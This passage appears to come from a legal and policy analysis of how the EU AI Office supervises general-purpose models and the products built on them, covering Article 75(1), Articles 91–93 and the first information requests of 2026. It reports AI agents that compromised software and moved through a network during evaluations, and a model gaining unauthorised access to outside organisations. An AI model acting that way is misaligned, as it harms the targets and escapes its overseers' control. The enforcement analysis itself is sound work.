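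A blog post does not replace the report to the AI Office. The first report must include the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and any recommendations for the authorities. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Code does not require signatories to publish any of these reports, so outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI met the deadline. The duty to report already applied in July, although the Commission could not yet enforce the model rules.

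There had been earlier warnings. OpenAI says that agents used the package software to communicate with one another in May, and that in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board to move through the network. Axios reports that the on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation.

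The June alert could not have started the five-day period for an attack that had not yet happened. It looks like what the Code calls a "near miss", when a serious incident could have occurred but did not. Signatories don't have to report near misses separately, but they must consider them when identifying risks. The AI Office therefore might not have heard about the June alert before the attack.

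Other signatories may also need to update their Model Reports because of the intrusion. Under Measure 7.6, a serious incident involving a "similar model" can be a reason for an update, and Anthropic or Google may well have models with comparable abilities. If either company justified accepting the risk by assuming that its sandboxes would contain its agents, it should retest that assumption.

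## Who supervises the model and the product

The Commission alone enforces the duties for general-purpose models, through the AI Office. For AI systems, the Act relies mostly on national market surveillance authorities. Under that division, our company would answer to the AI Office for its model and to a national authority for its chatbot, and the two could disagree about who should deal with a dangerous feature. Article 75(1) prevents this for most products that a provider builds on its own model.

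### Article 75(1) before and after the Omnibus

The original Article 75(1) let the AI Office monitor and supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model in it. It contained no exceptions, no mention of platforms and no statement that the Office's power was exclusive. A group that trained its model in one company and ran its chatbot from another could have argued that the two companies were separate providers.

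The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) replaced that paragraph. The AI Office is now "exclusively competent for the supervision and enforcement of the obligations under this Regulation" for two groups of systems. Point (a) covers a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or providers in the same "undertaking", made both. In EU competition law, an undertaking can consist of several companies under common control, so putting the model and the chatbot in separate subsidiaries no longer keeps the chatbot outside the AI Office's supervision. Point (b) covers systems that "constitute or that are integrated into" a very large online platform or search engine designated under the DSA, whoever made the model.

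Point (a) has four exceptions:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices
- systems in point 2 of Annex III, which are safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, as far as Article 74(6) covers them
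- systems in point 8 of Annex III that concern the administration of justice.

National authorities supervise these systems instead, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. If our company adapted its agent to keep a water utility's pumps running safely, a national authority would supervise that system and the AI Office would still supervise the model inside it. The exceptions apply only to point (a), so they do not seem to cover systems built into a designated platform.

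The AI Office's exclusive competence covers providers, but covers deployers only if they belong to the same undertaking. A hospital that uses our company's chatbot answers to its national authority for its own duties. The Lisbon firm's chatbot also falls under a national authority, even though it uses the same model and works the same way as our company's. A national authority that suspects a breach in our company's chatbot can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office must reply within four months.

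The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication. It sets no separate date for Article 75, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives the same date. The original version of Article 75(1) therefore never applied.

### Two sets of powers

The Commission's powers over models are in Articles 91 to 93 and 101, which the Omnibus did not change. For the systems in Article 75(1), the Omnibus added Articles 75a to 75d, which build on the powers of a market surveillance authority. The AI Office therefore has a different set of powers for each layer of the same product:

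| | General-purpose model | Provider's own AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Requests under Article 91 | Simple requests, which the provider may decline to answer, or binding decisions |
| Testing | Evaluation under Article 92 | Orders to give access to the system and explain it |
| Inspections of premises | None | Business premises in the EU, with a court's approval where national law requires it |
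| Corrective measures | Compliance measures, risk mitigation, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Compliance measures, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the system |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for banned practices, and 3% or €15 million for most other breaches |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

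For large companies, the maximum for each fine is the higher of the two figures. If our company had a turnover of €20 billion, it could be fined up to €600 million for breaching its model duties and up to €1.4 billion for a banned practice. The daily penalty could reach about €2.7 million.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a model's provider for the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

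Although Article 91 concerns the model, the AI Office can ask about a product if the answers help show whether the provider meets its model obligations. The Office could ask our company how long its agent can run unattended, because that affects the cyber risk, but it would have no reason to ask how the company bills its customers.

The AI Office's power to request information under Article 91 is most useful when one company makes both the model and the product. Article 91 applies only to the model's provider, so the Office cannot use it to question the Lisbon firm about its chatbot. It can only ask our company about that chatbot.

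### Can the Office test the model with the product's tools?

Article 92 allows the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, to evaluate a model if the answers under Article 91 are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

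The "tools" in that phrase are ways to access the model, not the browser or code interpreter that an agent uses. The phrase therefore does not settle whether the Office can test an agent.

The AI Office can almost certainly attach its own tools to a model it is testing. With API access to our company's model, its testers could add a browser and a terminal, write a loop to run them, and see whether the model can break into a practice network. Article 92 doesn't require them to test the model without tools, and recital 110 lists access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk. The Office also appears to be planning for such tests. The European Commission says the Office's call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety included a separate lot on evaluating AI agents.

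It is less certain that the Office can require access to our company's own scaffolding. The company could object that Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and that the planning loop belongs to the system. A signatory of the Code would find this hard to argue, because the Code treats versions with different tools as versions of the model. But the Code cannot expand the Commission's powers, and a non-signatory has not accepted the Code's definition.

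The better reading is that the Office can demand the agent's scaffolding when the systemic risk under investigation depends on that scaffolding. Article 92 exists partly so that the Office can investigate such risks, and the Office might miss a danger if it tested the model with a worse scaffold than the company's. This argument does not cover parts of the product unrelated to the risk.

The Office could also try Article 75a, which lets it order a provider to give access to the AI system itself, but only to supervise the duties that apply to the system. For example, the Office could check whether the agent tells people they are dealing with an AI. Using the power only to measure the agent's hacking ability would be harder to justify, unless the Office could point to a rule for AI systems that the agent might be breaking.

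Article 92(6) requires the Commission to adopt an implementing act setting out in detail how it will conduct evaluations and involve independent experts. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes new "structures and competencies" but does not mention such an act. Rules on which tools testers may demand, how long they may run the model and how many copies they may run at once would settle much of the uncertainty.

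### Corrective measures and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the provider reduce that risk.

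The Commission's first power under Article 93, to order compliance measures, does not mention Article 55. If our company tested its model badly, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, but could not simply use this power to order better tests. To require risk mitigation, the Commission would first have to carry out its own evaluation of the model. Oddly, Article 93 sets no such condition for ordering the model's withdrawal, though a court would probably expect strong evidence to justify it.

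Mitigation under Article 93 can affect the product, because the article does not limit mitigation to retraining. The Commission could ask our company to shorten the agent's running time or put a filter in front of its terminal. Withdrawing the model instead would stop the chatbot, the agent and every product that API customers had built on it.

An order against the system could be narrower, for example requiring the provider to remove the agent but letting it keep the chatbot available. But the Office could issue such an order only if the system broke the rules for systems. An agent that can break into well-defended servers may not be high-risk under the Act, and it may comply with every transparency rule. In that case, the Office could rely only on its powers over models.

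In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks ordering a company to stop using a system until it can prove compliance could hurt more than a single penalty.

The maximum fine for a misleading answer also depends on whether the request concerns a model or a system. According to an article on Mondaq, it is 3% of turnover or €15 million for a model, and 1% or €7.5 million for a system. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a maximum of either €600 million or €200 million for the same false statement about the same agent.

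### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before these became public. At the end of July, an official told reporters that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", according to a report carried by Euronext.

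The formal requests followed within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right for all of them, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests. The Commission confirmed this number on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The most likely date is therefore 24 August, although it comes from a lawyer who represents providers, not from the Commission.

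Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. It asked for those summaries and an account of how the companies comply with copyright law. The other set, on safety and security, asked how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, how independent evaluators test the models, and how providers monitor them after release. Mätzler similarly reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

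The questions about monitoring also apply to the product. When a model runs in our company's chatbot and agent, much of the evidence on how people use it is in those products' logs, so a company that answered only for its API would leave out most of what it knows.

Mätzler reports that each request was titled "Simple request for information". A provider may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system. Article 91 has no such category, however, and under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request about its model. A company that treated a reply as voluntary because of the title would be taking a considerable risk.

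The Commission has not published the recipients' names. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report from October, says that the recipients included Chinese companies and that a request does not establish an infringement. The Commission was still reviewing the replies at that point.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two companies known to have received requests from the AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office questioned them about the Hugging Face intrusion and about an Anthropic model's "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests dealt with "security, external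 evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Her description closely matches Mondaq's description of the safety set, so these were probably the August requests.

Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Both happened during the companies' own tests rather than in a customer's product, so the Commission can make little use of the rules for systems. The first enforcement of Article 55 may therefore depend on how far the duties for models cover a provider's internal use.

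In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The newsletter mentions no evaluation under Article 92 and no fine. If the new answers are also insufficient, the Commission will have one of the two grounds for an evaluation.

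### One supervisor, different duties

The AI Office supervises both the model and the product, so if our company's agent attacked a hospital's network, the Office could start investigating without first deciding whether the fault lay in the model or the scaffolding. Evidence from an inspection of the agent could also support a case under Article 55, because Article 75a(8) limits the use of information about systems to "the purpose of this Regulation", which appears to include the duties for models.

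Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, authorities may use information from a Digital Services Act (DSA) case to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. The Commission therefore cannot pass its DSA file on Grok to the AI Office without the company's consent, even though it is responsible for both laws.

The boundary between model and product matters much more when the Office has to prove a breach, because it must then name a duty, and few duties apply to the chatbot yet. The transparency rules and the bans already apply, but most of the postponed high-risk duties do not. Until they do, the Office will often need Article 55 to deal with a severe risk from an agent, so it will have to show that the risk comes from the model's capabilities.

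Who can complain also depends on whether the breach concerns the model or the system. According to Help Net Security, anyone can use the AI Office's complaints tool to report a suspected breach by an AI system, but not a breach of the model duties in Articles 53 to 55. Only downstream providers can complain about those duties. If our company sold no API access, its only downstream provider would be itself, so nobody else could file such a complaint against it. An employee could still report a problem anonymously through the whistleblower tool, which covers both models and systems.

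### The Office's staff

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people just before its enforcement powers took effect. The chairs of the Code expected about 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties, which would leave roughly two to seven staff per provider. That is not many people to read a provider's reports, question its engineers and test its models, especially if they also have to build tools and scaffolding comparable to the provider's own.

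The policy organisation Pour Demain considers the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, it and other organisations say that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results, and to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market.

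Virkkunen was asked in the European Parliament whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce these rules, and replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

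This reasonably addresses the concern about expertise, but not the concern about having too few staff. Outside experts can run tests, but the Office's own staff still have to decide what to test and whether the results justify an order. Testing will also be expensive, judging by what ARC Prize spent on GPT-6 Astra.

The Omnibus added a rule that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but it leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. It also lets the Office recover its full enforcement costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules, but adds no similar provision for models, whose evaluations are likely to cost the most.
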